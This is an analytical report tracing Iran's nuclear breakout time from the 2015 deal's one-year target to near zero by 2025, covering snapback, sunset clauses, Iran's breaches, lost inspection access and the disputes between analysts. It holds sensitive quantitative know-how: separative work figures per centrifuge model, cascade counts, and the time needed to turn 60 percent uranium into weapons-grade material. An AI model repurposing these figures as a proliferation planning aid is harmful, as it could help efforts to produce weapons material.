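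In 2003, Iran spent months cleaning a centrifuge workshop at the Kalaye Electric Company, but inspectors still found enriched uranium particles because the cleaners had missed a ventilation duct. At Lavizan-Shian, which Western governments linked to weapons research, Iran demolished the buildings and removed the soil before inspectors arrived, and they found no trace of nuclear material.

How quickly Iran could break out at a secret plant also depends on how large a plant it could hide. Three hundred IR-6s at 6.5 SWU each, the institute's estimate for that model, would deliver 1,950 SWU a year. They would need almost three years to make a significant quantity from natural uranium, or about a year if Iran could also secretly divert enough LEU. The plant would have to escape detection throughout that time, and the deal barred Iran from mass-producing IR-6s in the first ten years. The 24-day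 rule was a more serious weakness for detecting weaponization research, which may involve no uranium, than for detecting secret enrichment.

### How snapback was meant to work

The UN had taken years to assemble its sanctions on Iran, and Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to restore them. The negotiators got around the veto by reversing the question put to the Security Council. *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which the Council adopted on 20 July 2015, set out the procedure.

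A participant with a complaint would normally take it first to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both would then have another 15 days, and the Commission would have 5 more to consider the board's opinion. A participant that was still dissatisfied could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president had to do so. Unless the resolution passed, six earlier sanctions resolutions would automatically come back into force when the 30 days ended.

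Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing their continued suspension. The resolution encouraged participants to go through the Joint Commission first but, as Samore reads it, did not require them to. A complaint about a suspicious site that went through every stage would take 89 days (24 for access, 35 for the dispute and 30 in the Council), plus the time the IAEA spent asking for explanations. The 89 days are about a quarter of the one-year breakout time, and the sanctions would begin to affect Iran's economy only after the whole process had ended.

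Snapback was also an all-or-nothing penalty. Iran said it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its side of the deal, so snapback was poorly suited to small violations such as an extra 20 kg of LEU. Albright asked Congress to prepare smaller penalties, such as blocking imports through the procurement channel. Samore thought threatening snapback might prove more useful than carrying it out, especially when the suspected violation was minor or ambiguous.

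The snapback procedure was due to expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption. US officials said the P5+1 had privately agreed to seek a five-year extension, but Iran rejected the idea. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, less than two months before the deadline.

### The sunset dispute

The limits that produced the one-year figure were temporary, and the most important ones would expire at different times. In January 2026, Iran could begin replacing its IR-1s with better centrifuges. In January 2031, the limits on Iran's stock of enriched uranium and on the enrichment level would end, along with the ban on enrichment at Fordow and the 24-day access rule.

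President Barack Obama told NPR, the American public radio network, in April 2015 that in years 13, 14 and 15 Iran might have advanced centrifuges, and "at that point the breakout times would have shrunk almost down to zero." Opponents of the deal quoted the remark for years. A State Department spokeswoman said that he had mixed up his words and was describing what would happen without a deal.

#### Iran's enrichment plan

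Outsiders could not calculate the breakout time after year ten, because the number of machines Iran would be allowed to install was in an unpublished document, Iran's "enrichment and enrichment R&D plan". The deal committed Iran to follow this plan, which it gave to the IAEA. The P5+1 governments had copies, and the US administration gave one to Congress. The Associated Press obtained the plan and reported its contents in July 2016. The Institute for Science and International Security also saw a copy and quoted most of it two weeks later.

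Under the plan, Iran would expand gradually:

- **At the end of year 8,** it would begin making parts for up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, but without rotors.
- **From year 11 to year 13,** it would install 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s and phase out its IR-1s.
- **By the end of year 13,** it would also be testing one full cascade of 150 IR-6s and one of 84 IR-8s.

The number of IR-2ms or IR-4s Iran could install depended on each machine's measured annual output. The limit was 3,500 machines at 3.6 SWU or less and 2,500 at 5 SWU or more. At either threshold, the total was about 12,500 SWU a year. The formula did not reduce the number further for machines above 5 SWU, so 2,500 machines at 6 SWU each would give Iran 15,000 SWU a year.

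The institute added 975 SWU for the IR-6 cascade and 1,092 for the IR-8s, for a total of 14,567 SWU a year by January 2029. That was about three times the capacity of the 5,060 IR-1s, so the institute divided the twelve-month breakout time by three and got four months. Its earlier estimate for year 13, made without the plan, had been six months. By the separative work equation, 4,400 SWU would take 3.6 months at 14,567 SWU a year. Both of the shorter estimates depend on the advanced machines working as planned, and the IR-4 had not worked well so far.

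The 300 kg limit would still lengthen breakout at this stage, because without it the same machines could start from a full supply of LEU and produce a significant quantity in less than two months. That limit and the limit on the enrichment level would both lapse two years later, and Iran had said that it wanted to expand its capacity to 100,000 SWU a year. At that capacity, a plant would need about a week to produce a significant quantity if it had enough LEU, and about two days if it had enough 20 percent uranium. "Almost down to zero" was therefore an exaggeration for year 13, but a fair description of the breakout time Iran could eventually reach after year 15.

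#### The critics' case and the defenders' reply

Critics argued that the deal only postponed the danger and might leave Iran in a better position when the danger returned. Albright, whose institute took no position on whether Congress should approve the deal, doubted that the United States would still have as much leverage in ten or fifteen years. He pointed to the 1994 agreement that North Korea had renounced within ten years. He also expected inspections to become inadequate once the breakout time was very short, because Iran could produce enough material for one or two weapons before inspectors found out. Opponents in Congress wanted a longer deal, or one whose limits would end only when Iran's behavior changed. Samore thought that after 15 years of Iranian compliance, few governments would want to bring back sanctions over something the deal allowed.

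Defenders replied that without a temporary limit there would probably be none. Iran could have expanded its program immediately, with less monitoring, and might have reached a breakout time of weeks or days long before 2031. The sanctions coalition would probably break up if the United States rejected an agreement that the other powers supported. Some commitments had no end date, including a ban on several kinds of work useful for designing a bomb. The United States would also keep the option of using force. Some supporters hoped that trade and a lower risk of war would weaken those in Tehran who advocated nuclear weapons.

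Some defenders also understated how soon the limits would loosen. The Arms Control Association wrote that Iran's total enrichment capacity would stay the same in years 11 to 13, but the plan allowed it to triple in that period. The critics were right about the later breakout times, but those times were not much shorter than the two to three months Iran already had in 2015. Samore reports that some contributors to the guide expected a similar figure in year 15, while others thought it might be a few weeks. The deal therefore gave at least ten years of longer warning. Whether that justified lifting the sanctions depended on what would happen in Iran and in Washington during those years, which nobody could predict by calculating enrichment work.

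### The record to May 2018

Before sanctions relief began, the IAEA had to report on Iran's past weapons research. In December 2015, it concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued afterward. It found no credible signs of any after 2009. Iran still denied that it had ever sought a bomb. The IAEA's board closed the investigation anyway, roughly as Albright had feared and Samore had expected.

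From January 2016 to May 2018, the IAEA regularly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits on centrifuges, enrichment level and enriched uranium. The deal allowed Iran 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains 203 kg of uranium. In February 2018, Iran had about 110 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 percent, a little over half its allowance. By the same calculation as before, its breakout time was then about a month longer than the deal required.

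Iran did exceed one figure in the deal, the 130 tonnes given for heavy water, which reactors like the one at Arak use to slow neutrons. Its stock went slightly over that amount twice in 2016, and each time Iran sent the excess abroad. The deal gives 130 tonnes as an estimate of Iran's needs and says that Iran should make any excess available for export, so the two sides could argue about whether this was a violation. The excess did not affect the breakout time for uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security reported in 2016 that Iran seemed to want more centrifuge parts than it needed for repairs. The deal allowed production "consistent" with Iran's enrichment plan but did not define the word.

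The Trump administration certified to Congress in April and July 2017 that Iran was complying. In October, Trump refused to certify this again. He accused Iran of several violations, including the excess heavy water, but his formal reason for refusing was that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up. On 9 May 2018, the day after Trump announced the US withdrawal, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. JINSA's *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019) dates the first official breach to 1 July 2019, when Iran exceeded the limit on its stock of low-enriched uranium.

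## 2018 to 2020: US withdrawal and Iran's first breaches

### The reasons for withdrawal

President Trump explained the US withdrawal in a White House speech on 8 May 2018, *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Trump, 2018). He called the deal's sunsets "totally unacceptable" and said that even if Iran complied fully, it could soon be "on the verge of a nuclear breakout". He objected that inspectors had no unqualified right to visit many important sites, including military ones, and that the deal ignored Iran's ballistic missiles and its support for armed groups in the region, which he said Iran had financed with money from sanctions relief. Israel had published Iranian documents on past weapons work the week before, and Trump took them as proof that Iran had lied. He expected Iran's leaders to refuse new talks at first but eventually want "a new and lasting deal".

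Trump signed a memorandum the same day, titled *Ceasing United States Participation in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. In it, he repeated his complaint about heavy water and added that Iran had publicly refused to let the IAEA into military sites. He did not accuse Iran in either text of having too many centrifuges or too much enriched uranium.

Trump's breakout warning was misleading about the near future. In May 2018 Iran's breakout time was a little over a year, and the deal's limits would have kept it near a year until January 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, Trump's director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, was still giving a similar figure in January 2019. The warning was more accurate about the years after 2031, when breakout could have taken days.

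European leaders shared several of Trump's concerns. In the *Joint statement from Chancellor Merkel, Prime Minister May and President Macron* (2018), issued that day, they agreed that Iran's program would need a new long-term framework after 2025 and that missiles and regional conflicts needed attention. But they wanted to build on the deal. They noted that the IAEA had found Iran to be complying, and said Iran should keep receiving sanctions relief as long as it complied.

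### Sanctions and Europe's response

The United States restored its sanctions in two stages. On 7 August 2018 it targeted Iran's purchases of dollars, its trade in gold and metals, and its car industry, according to the White House. On 5 November it added oil, shipping, ports and dealings with Iran's central bank. Many of these were secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign companies for doing business with Iran, so a European manufacturer that stayed in Iran risked losing its American customers and banks.

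The oil sanctions mattered most. Iran's oil exports recovered to about 2.5 million barrels a day after the deal took effect, according to The Cipher Brief. In November 2018 the administration gave eight buyers temporary waivers, and five of them bought enough to keep Iran's total sales above 1 million barrels a day. On 22 April 2019 it announced that it would not renew the waivers. It aimed to stop Iran's oil exports entirely (Mairson, 2019, *The Step-by-Step Unravelling of the Iran Nuclear Deal*).

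The EU updated a law that forbade European companies from obeying the American sanctions. Dozens of them left Iran anyway or dropped plans to invest there. In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany founded INSTEX, a trading company meant to let businesses trade without sending money between Europe and Iran. It was intended at first for food, medicine and medical devices. A European importer of Iranian goods would pay a European exporter, and the Iranian buyer of the European goods would pay the Iranian seller.

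This works only if trade is roughly balanced. Without oil, Europe sold Iran far more than it bought, so INSTEX needed a supply of euros that European governments never arranged. Even if INSTEX had succeeded, it would have done little for Iran without oil. It completed one transaction, in March 2020, for about €500,000 worth of medicine, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*. When the shareholders dissolved the company in 2023, they said Iran had blocked every later proposal for political reasons, according to the Associated Press's *Europe dissolves Iran trade system that never took off* (2023). Bourse & Bazaar's writer, who had co-written the first public proposal for such a company, agreed that Iran had been uncooperative but mostly blamed the Europeans.

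### Iran's five steps

On the day of the withdrawal, President Hassan Rouhani told Iran's atomic agency to prepare for industrial-scale enrichment, according to PoliticsHome's *Theresa May condemns Donald Trump*. In June 2018 Iran resumed production of natural uranium hexafluoride and announced a new factory for centrifuge rotors, but it stayed within the deal's main limits for another year. JINSA noted one possible exception in May 2019, a test cascade of 33 IR-6 centrifuges, though Iran's enrichment plan allowed only about ten.

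On 3 May 2019 the US State Department warned that anyone who took enriched uranium out of Iran in exchange for natural uranium could face sanctions. Iran had relied on such exchanges to keep its enriched uranium stockpile below 300 kg. It could still have stayed below that amount by diluting the excess or enriching less.

Five days later, on the anniversary of the withdrawal, Iran's Supreme National Security Council announced that Iran would stop observing the limits on enriched uranium and heavy water. It gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore Iran's banking and oil trade, and threatened to abandon further commitments "step by step" if they failed. It promised to resume each commitment once they met its demands. Iran claimed a right to stop observing the limits under the deal's dispute clause, which addresses what a party may do when a complaint remains unresolved. The full text of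 the announcement is in Iran Watch's *SNSC in a Statement Addressing Nuclear Deal Parties* (2019).

The dates and quantities below come mostly from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020) and The Iran Primer. The effects come from the separative work equation, with 0.85 SWU a year for each IR-1, 3.7 for each IR-2m or IR-4, and 6.5 for each IR-6.

| Date | Limit | What Iran did | Effect on breakout time |
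|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | 300 kg of low-enriched hexafluoride, containing 202.8 kg of uranium | Exceeded the limit; held 372.3 kg of uranium by November | Nearly a month shorter for each extra 100 kg of hexafluoride; about 10 months by November from this step alone |
| 8 July 2019 | Enrichment to 3.67 percent | Enriched to as much as 4.5 percent | Almost none at first; 13 percent less work for one weapon once the stock was large enough |
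| 25 September 2019 | No accumulation of enriched uranium from advanced centrifuges | Started with 20 IR-4s and 20 IR-6s; by June 2020 also had cascades of 164 IR-2ms, 164 IR-4s and 135 IR-6s | Small at first; by June 2020 the three large cascades added up to 2,100 SWU a year, about half the output of the IR-1s at Natanz |
| 9 November 2019 | No enrichment at Fordow | Began enriching there; used all 1,044 IR-1s from 22 January 2020 | A fifth more IR-1 capacity, enough to cut 12 months to about 10 |
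| 5 January 2020 | Number of centrifuges, and all other operational limits | Announced that it would observe none of them | None directly |

Iran's atomic energy chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said in November 2019 that the enriched uranium stock had passed 500 kg, while the IAEA's figure was 372.3 kg. Salehi was apparently counting the weight of uranium hexafluoride, since 372.3 kg of uranium makes about 550 kg of hexafluoride. Iran also exceeded the heavy-water figure that month by 1.5 tonnes.

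The fifth step came days after the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. It changed little in practice, although it sounded like the end of the deal. Ten months later, Iran was still using only 5,060 IR-1s in the main plant at Natanz, according to the IAEA report in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2020).

### From twelve months to about three

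By late May 2020 Iran had 1,571.6 kg of enriched uranium. About 483 kg, from small research cascades, was enriched to no more than 2 percent, and the remaining 1,088 kg to between 2 and 4.5 percent. The Arms Control Association reported breakout estimates of three to six months. It attributed the wide range to uncertainty about the advanced centrifuges and to the mix of enrichment levels in the stock.

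The equation gives a similar answer and indicates which steps mattered. Starting from 4.5 percent, a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes about 590 kg of uranium and 1,670 SWU. Iran had more than enough uranium, so the time depended on which centrifuges it used:

- **The 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz:** 4.6 months.
- **These and the 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow:** 3.9 months.
- **All of these and the three large advanced cascades:** 2.7 months, if the advanced machines performed as rated.

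Set-up time and losses in real cascades would lengthen all three.

Most of the fall in breakout time from twelve months therefore came from the stockpile. Iran could have brought its breakout time below five months just by keeping the enriched uranium its permitted centrifuges produced and enriching it slightly further, without reopening Fordow or running any advanced centrifuges.

The same calculation explains why breakout time then fell more slowly. By November 2020 the total stock had reached 2,443 kg, over 50 percent more than in May, but the Institute for Science and International Security still estimated a breakout time of about three months. Iran already had enough LEU for one weapon, so to reduce the time much further it had to run more or better centrifuges or enrich to a higher level. That autumn it had installed a cascade of IR-2m centrifuges in the main Natanz plant but had not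 yet fed uranium into them. In December, after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran enacted a law that required many more advanced centrifuges and enrichment to 20 percent.

### Breakout time as leverage

Iran announced its steps, told the IAEA about them in advance and let inspectors check the results, whereas a government actually rushing to build a bomb would try to hide the work. Abbas Araghchi, the deputy foreign minister, said the steps had "political strategic significance". Iran wanted other governments to worry about its shrinking breakout time, and they would believe the IAEA's figures more readily than Iran's. Inspectors kept daily access to Natanz and Fordow, and during the pandemic the IAEA chartered aircraft to get them there. One notable gap was that Iran was making centrifuge rotors from carbon fiber that the agency did not have under continuous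 surveillance.

By breaching the limits gradually, Iran could set the Europeans repeated deadlines and still have further steps to threaten. This approach probably also lowered the risk of a military strike or a quick return of UN sanctions, since no single step was alarming enough to justify either. Rouhani said Iran could reverse these steps if Europe found a way for Iran to sell its oil and bring home the money.

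The steps also had to be reversible, or Iran would have had nothing to trade. It could dilute the extra uranium within days or weeks, stop enriching at Fordow and put the advanced centrifuges back into storage. This fits Tristan Volpe's account of nuclear latency as leverage, in which a state has to make both its threat and its promise of restraint believable. But Iran could not undo what its engineers learned by running advanced centrifuges. The Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA's Nuclear Limits* predicted that this knowledge would only slightly affect the twelve-month breakout time if all sides returned to the deal, because inspectors would immediately notice Iran reinstalling the machines.

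The steps failed as a bargaining tactic. Brookes, Schaefer and Phillips (2020) report in *Iran Nuclear Deal*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that the Europeans could not replace Iran's oil sales and that the deal's formal dispute procedure was under way by late January 2020. In May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo accused Iran of "nuclear extortion" and ended sanctions waivers for foreign work on Iranian nuclear projects, according to USIP's *U.S. Ends Sanctions Waivers for Iran Nuclear Projects*. The two governments also disagreed sharply about what a new deal should contain. On the day of the first breach, the White House said it had been a mistake to let Iran enrich uranium "at any level", so returning to the 2015 limits would not have satisfied Washington.

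### Withdrawal or a weak deal?

Supporters of the deal blamed the withdrawal for Iran's escalation, and the timing supports them. Iran kept to the main limits for more than three years, including nearly fourteen months after the United States left, and announced its first step away from the deal two weeks after Washington moved to end Iranian oil exports. In May 2019 the Arms Control Association warned, in *Understanding the U.S. Moves on JCPOA Nonproliferation Project Waivers*, that Iran had "fewer and fewer incentives" to comply. Iran's later conduct also looks more like bargaining than a rush to build a weapon. It left thousands of IR-1s in monitored storage, and in June 2020 the State Department still judged that Iran was not doing the key work needed to design a weapon.

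The timing does not prove that Iran would have kept its commitments indefinitely if the United States had stayed in the deal. Iran could still have diluted uranium to stay within the limit, so the sanctions did not force it to exceed that limit. But its decision to do so was predictable, because it had lost most of the deal's benefits.

Critics answered that Iran could escalate only because the deal had left it the means. JINSA wrote in July 2019 that the first breaches showed "just how reversible the JCPOA's constraints are". Iran said it had quadrupled its production of LEU within six weeks of its May announcement. It had kept the Fordow plant and 1,044 centrifuges there, and it was enriching uranium at the site four days after Rouhani announced the step. The advanced centrifuges came from a research program that the deal had restricted but not ended.

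This evidence supports the critics' claims about what Iran could do, but not their claims about its motives. Stricter terms on Fordow and centrifuge research would also have made less difference than the critics implied, because the stockpile accounted for most of the lost breakout time. Any deal that left Iran a working enrichment plant of that size would have had the same weakness, and Iran had refused to give up enrichment. The breaches also do not show whether Trump was right about the sunsets, since every limit that Iran broke in 2019 had more than six years left.

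## 2021 to June 2025: enrichment to 60 percent

### The law of December 2020

In 2019 Iran's government chose each breach of the deal and could stop at any time. Parliament removed much of that freedom with a law on 2 December 2020, a few days after the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law*, the law required Iran to produce 120 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent each year and to have at least 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges enriching at Natanz within three months. Iran also had to reduce inspections if the other parties did not lift sanctions on oil and banking.

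Iran explained the law in a note that the IAEA published as *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Iran called the law a "calibrated strategic reaction" to American sanctions and European inaction, and said it would reverse the steps if the other parties fully lifted the sanctions.

Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent at Fordow on 4 January 2021. Operators connected the six IR-1 cascades there into three pairs and fed them uranium enriched to up to 5 percent. Rafael Grossi, who had succeeded Yukiya Amano as head of the IAEA, expected them to produce about 10 kg of 20 percent uranium a month, the pace the law required.

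On 11 April 2021 an attack cut the power to the underground halls at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security (2021) reported that the plant's output of enriched uranium fell by more than half. According to the IAEA, Iran began enriching to 60 percent in the pilot plant next door six days after the attack. Iran said it needed the material for research reactors and a future submarine program, but no other state without nuclear weapons enriches to that level. Iran went from 5 percent to 60 without the usual step at 20, which gave its engineers practice that would be useful in a breakout.

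In *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* (October 2021), Brewer, a former US National Intelligence Council official, thought Israel had almost certainly carried out the attack. Brewer argued that sabotage might be worth the risk of escalation if it kept Iran from mastering advanced centrifuges, but it didn't stop Iran for long. The table, based on IAEA reports, counts the full cascades that were enriching uranium at the two main plants. Most cascades have between 160 and 175 machines.

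| Plant and centrifuge | End of August 2022 | End of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, IR-1 | 36 | 36 |
| Natanz, IR-2m | 6 | 31 |
| Natanz, IR-4 | 2 | 12 |
| Natanz, IR-6 | 2 | 3 |
| Fordow, IR-1 | 6 | 6 |
| Fordow, IR-6 | 2 | 7 |

Iran Watch estimated the output of the centrifuges running in May 2025 at about 47,000 SWU a year, nearly twelve times that of the 5,060 IR-1s the deal had allowed. IR-1s contributed only an eighth of the 2025 output. Including idle machines and the pilot plant, Iran had 125 full cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges.

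### What inspectors could no longer see

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants under ordinary safeguards, but about once a week instead of daily on request. Iran let the IAEA's cameras keep running at its centrifuge workshops and other sites, but kept the recordings and agreed to hand them over if the deal came back into force.

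That arrangement lasted until June 2022, when Iran had the IAEA remove 27 cameras and the instrument that continuously measured enrichment at Natanz. Grossi warned that within three or four weeks the gap in monitoring would be a "fatal blow" to reviving the deal. In May 2023 Iran allowed the IAEA to reinstall some cameras but still withheld the recordings.

Inspectors could still measure the two main inputs to a breakout estimate. They could count the installed cascades and measure the enriched uranium once it left them, relying on Iran's own figures only for the small amount still inside. They could also detect irregularities. Samples they took at Fordow in January 2023 contained particles enriched to as much as 84 percent, though the IAEA later verified that Iran had not accumulated any uranium above 60 percent.

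Inspectors could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran had built but not installed at a declared plant. By May 2025 the IAEA had concluded that it could never reconstruct the missing records. Estimates of breakout at the declared plants therefore remained about as good as before, but the risk of sneak-out became much harder to judge.

The missing machines also mattered more as the stock of 60 percent uranium grew. Iran Watch calculated that a secret plant with 3,000 IR-6s would need two and a half months to make one weapon's worth from natural uranium. Making a significant quantity from 60 percent uranium would take 126 SWU, according to the separative work equation. A single cascade of 174 IR-6s, each providing 6.6 SWU a year, could do that in about 40 days. Iran would first have had to remove the uranium from sites that inspectors monitored. The inspectors would probably have noticed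 within about a week, but would not have known where it went.

### Why a revived deal would not have restored a year

President Joe Biden took office in January 2021 intending to return to the deal if Iran did. A year later, US officials had concluded that its limits would no longer produce a breakout time of about twelve months, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized by Asharq Al-Awsat. The original estimate had depended on Iran exporting uranium and dismantling cascades, as it did in 2015 and could do again, and also on a judgment about which centrifuges Iran would trust in a crisis.

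Brewer explains that before the deal, analysts assumed a government risking a breakout would use the slow but familiar IR-1, because Iran had never enriched uranium with the thousand IR-2ms in its main plant. By late 2021 Iran had run IR-2ms in production for about a year, so Western analysts now expected it to rely on them. Removing the machines would not change that expectation.

Iran would also have the centrifuges available, because the deal let it keep them in storage. The official one-year estimate of breakout time did not account for Iran reinstalling its IR-2ms. Albright and Burkhard thought that doing so would cut the time to seven or eight months. Iran had since restarted an IR-2m cascade early in its breaches of the deal, which made the shorter estimate look more realistic.

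The most detailed estimate of breakout time under a revived deal came from opponents of the deal at JINSA. Misztal and Ruhe (2022), in *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0*, assumed that Iran would store about 3,000 centrifuges, some 1,850 of them advanced, and then take them out of storage for a breakout. They also calculated how long it would take if Iran finished its planned expansion before signing.

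| Step | Machines of February 2022 | After planned expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstall stored centrifuges | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Produce about 590 kg at 3.67 percent | 15 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Rearrange the cascades | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Produce about 140 kg at 20 percent | 4.7 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
| Produce about 28 kg at 90 percent | 1.5 weeks | 1 week |
| Total | 26.2 weeks | 19.2 weeks |

They reported these totals as 6.5 and 4.8 months, apparently by counting four weeks to a month, but in calendar months they are 6.0 and 4.4. The separative work equation supports the 6.0-month figure. Producing a significant quantity under the deal's limits takes about 4,400 SWU, and the February 2022 centrifuge fleet in Misztal and Ruhe's estimate could deliver about 11,400 SWU a year. Enrichment would therefore take 4.6 months, and reinstalling and rearranging machines would add five weeks.

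Supporters of the deal gave nearly the same estimate. The Arms Control Association's *The Last Chance to Restore Compliance with the 2015 Iran Nuclear Deal* (2022) estimated six months, and State Department officials would say only that it would be less than a year. The Arms Control Association expected breakout time to stay at six months until at least 2030, but Misztal and Ruhe expected it to shrink from January 2026, when Iran could start replacing its IR-1s, and to reach three months or less by 2030. Misztal and Ruhe had the better argument, because Iran's enrichment plan allowed its capacity to triple by January 2029.

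Restoring a one-year breakout time would have required stricter limits than those of 2015. Brewer suggested fewer centrifuges or less uranium, but expected Iran to refuse because the one-year figure was not in the deal and mattered mainly to Washington. Misztal and Ruhe wanted Iran to destroy its advanced centrifuges or ship them abroad. That would have lengthened the estimated breakout time, but since February 2021 nobody outside Iran had been able to check how many it had made.

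#### Would six months have been enough?

Robert Einhorn had declined in 2014 to name a correct breakout time, but he later told *The Wall Street Journal* that six months would be enough to respond to an open breakout, by force if necessary (Iran International's *US Officials*). Brewer saw "nothing magical" about a one-year breakout time and thought a shorter one would be manageable as long as the deal's inspections were in place.

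Misztal and Ruhe objected that a revived deal would delay Iran only "half as much for half as long" as the 2015 deal. The comparison is fair, but the 2015 terms were no longer on offer. They also wrote that breakout times below two months could make it hard to detect a dash and respond to it. Iran's breakout time was already below two months in early 2022, and they estimated that a revived deal would have raised it well above that. Their stronger objection was that the longer breakout time would last only a few years.

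### How the talks failed

The United States and Iran began indirect talks in Vienna in April 2021, with European diplomats carrying messages between them. The sixth round ended on 20 June, two days after Iranians elected Ebrahim Raisi, a hard-liner, as president (Israel Hayom's *US may rethink Iran approach if nuclear deal proves elusive, official says* (2021)). Raisi's government did not return to the talks until late November. An agreement seemed close by February 2022, but the talks stalled in March, and two days of negotiations in Doha at the end of June made no progress.

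Two Iranian demands were bigger obstacles than the nuclear limits. Iran wanted the United States to stop listing the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, as a terrorist organization. It also wanted guaranteed economic benefits, after one American president cancelled the sanctions relief that another had agreed to. Robert Malley, the US envoy, said Washington was ready to accept an outline from the EU and accused Iran of adding demands unrelated to the nuclear deal. Iran's foreign minister denied asking for anything beyond the deal.

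Another dispute was over uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. Iranian officials wanted the IAEA to close its investigation and threatened that the talks might suffer if it didn't, according to *U.N. Says Iran Has Enough Uranium to Produce Nuclear Weapon* (Norman, 2022). Iran raised the investigation again that September in its reply to a final EU text, and the talks never recovered.

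Each new cascade put pressure on the United States, but it also gave Iran's engineers more experience, which made the deal Iran was bargaining over less valuable to Washington. Iran had never produced uranium enriched to 60 percent or run advanced centrifuges on a large scale, whereas most of its steps in 2019 were things it had done before.

### The estimate approaches zero

On 14 May 2022 Iran held 43.1 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. A significant quantity at that level is about 42 kg, so for the first time Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. In *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, Albright and Burkhard (2022) put Iran's breakout time at zero, reasoning that it could make a crude explosive from 60 percent uranium without enriching it further. The usual definition of breakout requires weapons-grade uranium, which they thought Iran could produce within a few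 weeks using only a few cascades of advanced centrifuges.

US officials kept to the usual definition of breakout time. In March 2022 a State Department official gave a figure of as little as one week, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official, told Congress in February 2023 that it was about 12 days (Good Morning America). A month later General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said 10 to 15 days, according to the 2024 edition of the Congressional Research Service report. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said "one or two weeks" in July 2024 (DW), and the Defense Intelligence Agency said "probably less than one week" in May 2025.

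The table sets these estimates beside the IAEA's figures for Iran's stock, in kilograms of uranium.

| Date of stock figure | All enriched uranium | Most highly enriched part | Breakout estimates published that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 2,443 kg | Nothing above 4.5 percent | About 3 months (Institute for Science and International Security) |
| May 2021 | 3,241 kg | 2.4 kg at 60 percent | "A couple of months" (Brewer) |
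| May 2022 | 3,809 kg | 43.1 kg at 60 percent | As little as one week (State Department); under 10 days (Arms Control Association); zero (Albright and Burkhard) |
| May 2023 | 4,745 kg | 114.1 kg at 60 percent | About 12 days (Kahl); 10 to 15 days (Milley) |
| May 2024 | 6,201 kg | 142.1 kg at 60 percent | One or two weeks (Blinken) |
| 13 June 2025 | 9,875 kg | 440.9 kg at 60 percent | Probably less than one week (Defense Intelligence Agency) |

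Between May 2022 and June 2025, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew tenfold, while official estimates of breakout time ranged from one to two weeks. The estimates rose in 2023, although Iran had more material and more centrifuges than the year before. They also did not reflect changes in Iran's production rate. According to Israel National News, production of 60 percent uranium slowed to 3 kg a month between June and November 2023 and then rose to 9 kg a month. In December 2024 Iran began feeding two IR-6 cascades at Fordow with 20 percent uranium instead of 5 percent, and production at that plant alone rose to more than 34 kg a month.

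The estimates stopped tracking Iran's stock because so little enrichment was left to do. The 126 SWU needed for one weapon would have taken about four days with the centrifuges Iran was running in February 2022, and one day with those it was running in May 2025. Estimates of the time needed to rearrange cascades and get them running smoothly ranged from days to weeks, so the officials' figures probably depended more on their assumptions about set-up than on Iran's stock.

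A further reduction would also have made little difference to how much warning other governments got. In May 2022 Malley told senators that Iran could potentially produce enough material for a bomb "before we can know it, let alone stop it". Once Iran could do this between two weekly inspections, inspectors might miss a four-day breakout as easily as a one-day breakout. The Arms Control Association thought that an undetectable breakout had been a red line for Washington in late 2021, but the administration tolerated it a few months later.

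### Counting weapons instead of weeks

Analysts kept the calculation useful by changing the question. They had asked how long Iran would need for one weapon's worth of material, and now they asked how many weapons' worth it could produce in a given time. The Wisconsin Project had long preferred to count five weapons, and Albright and Burkhard did much the same in the paper that declared the breakout time to be zero. This was their timetable for June 2022:

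| Weapons' worth of HEU | Time from the start of a breakout | Starting material for the latest one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 60 percent, used as it was |
| 2 | 1 month | 20 percent |
| 3 | 1.5 months | 20 percent and 4.5 percent |
| 4 | 2.75 months | 4.5 percent |
| 5 | 6 months | 4.5 percent and natural uranium |

The intervals lengthen because Iran would have used its best material first. A sixth weapon's worth would have taken several months more.

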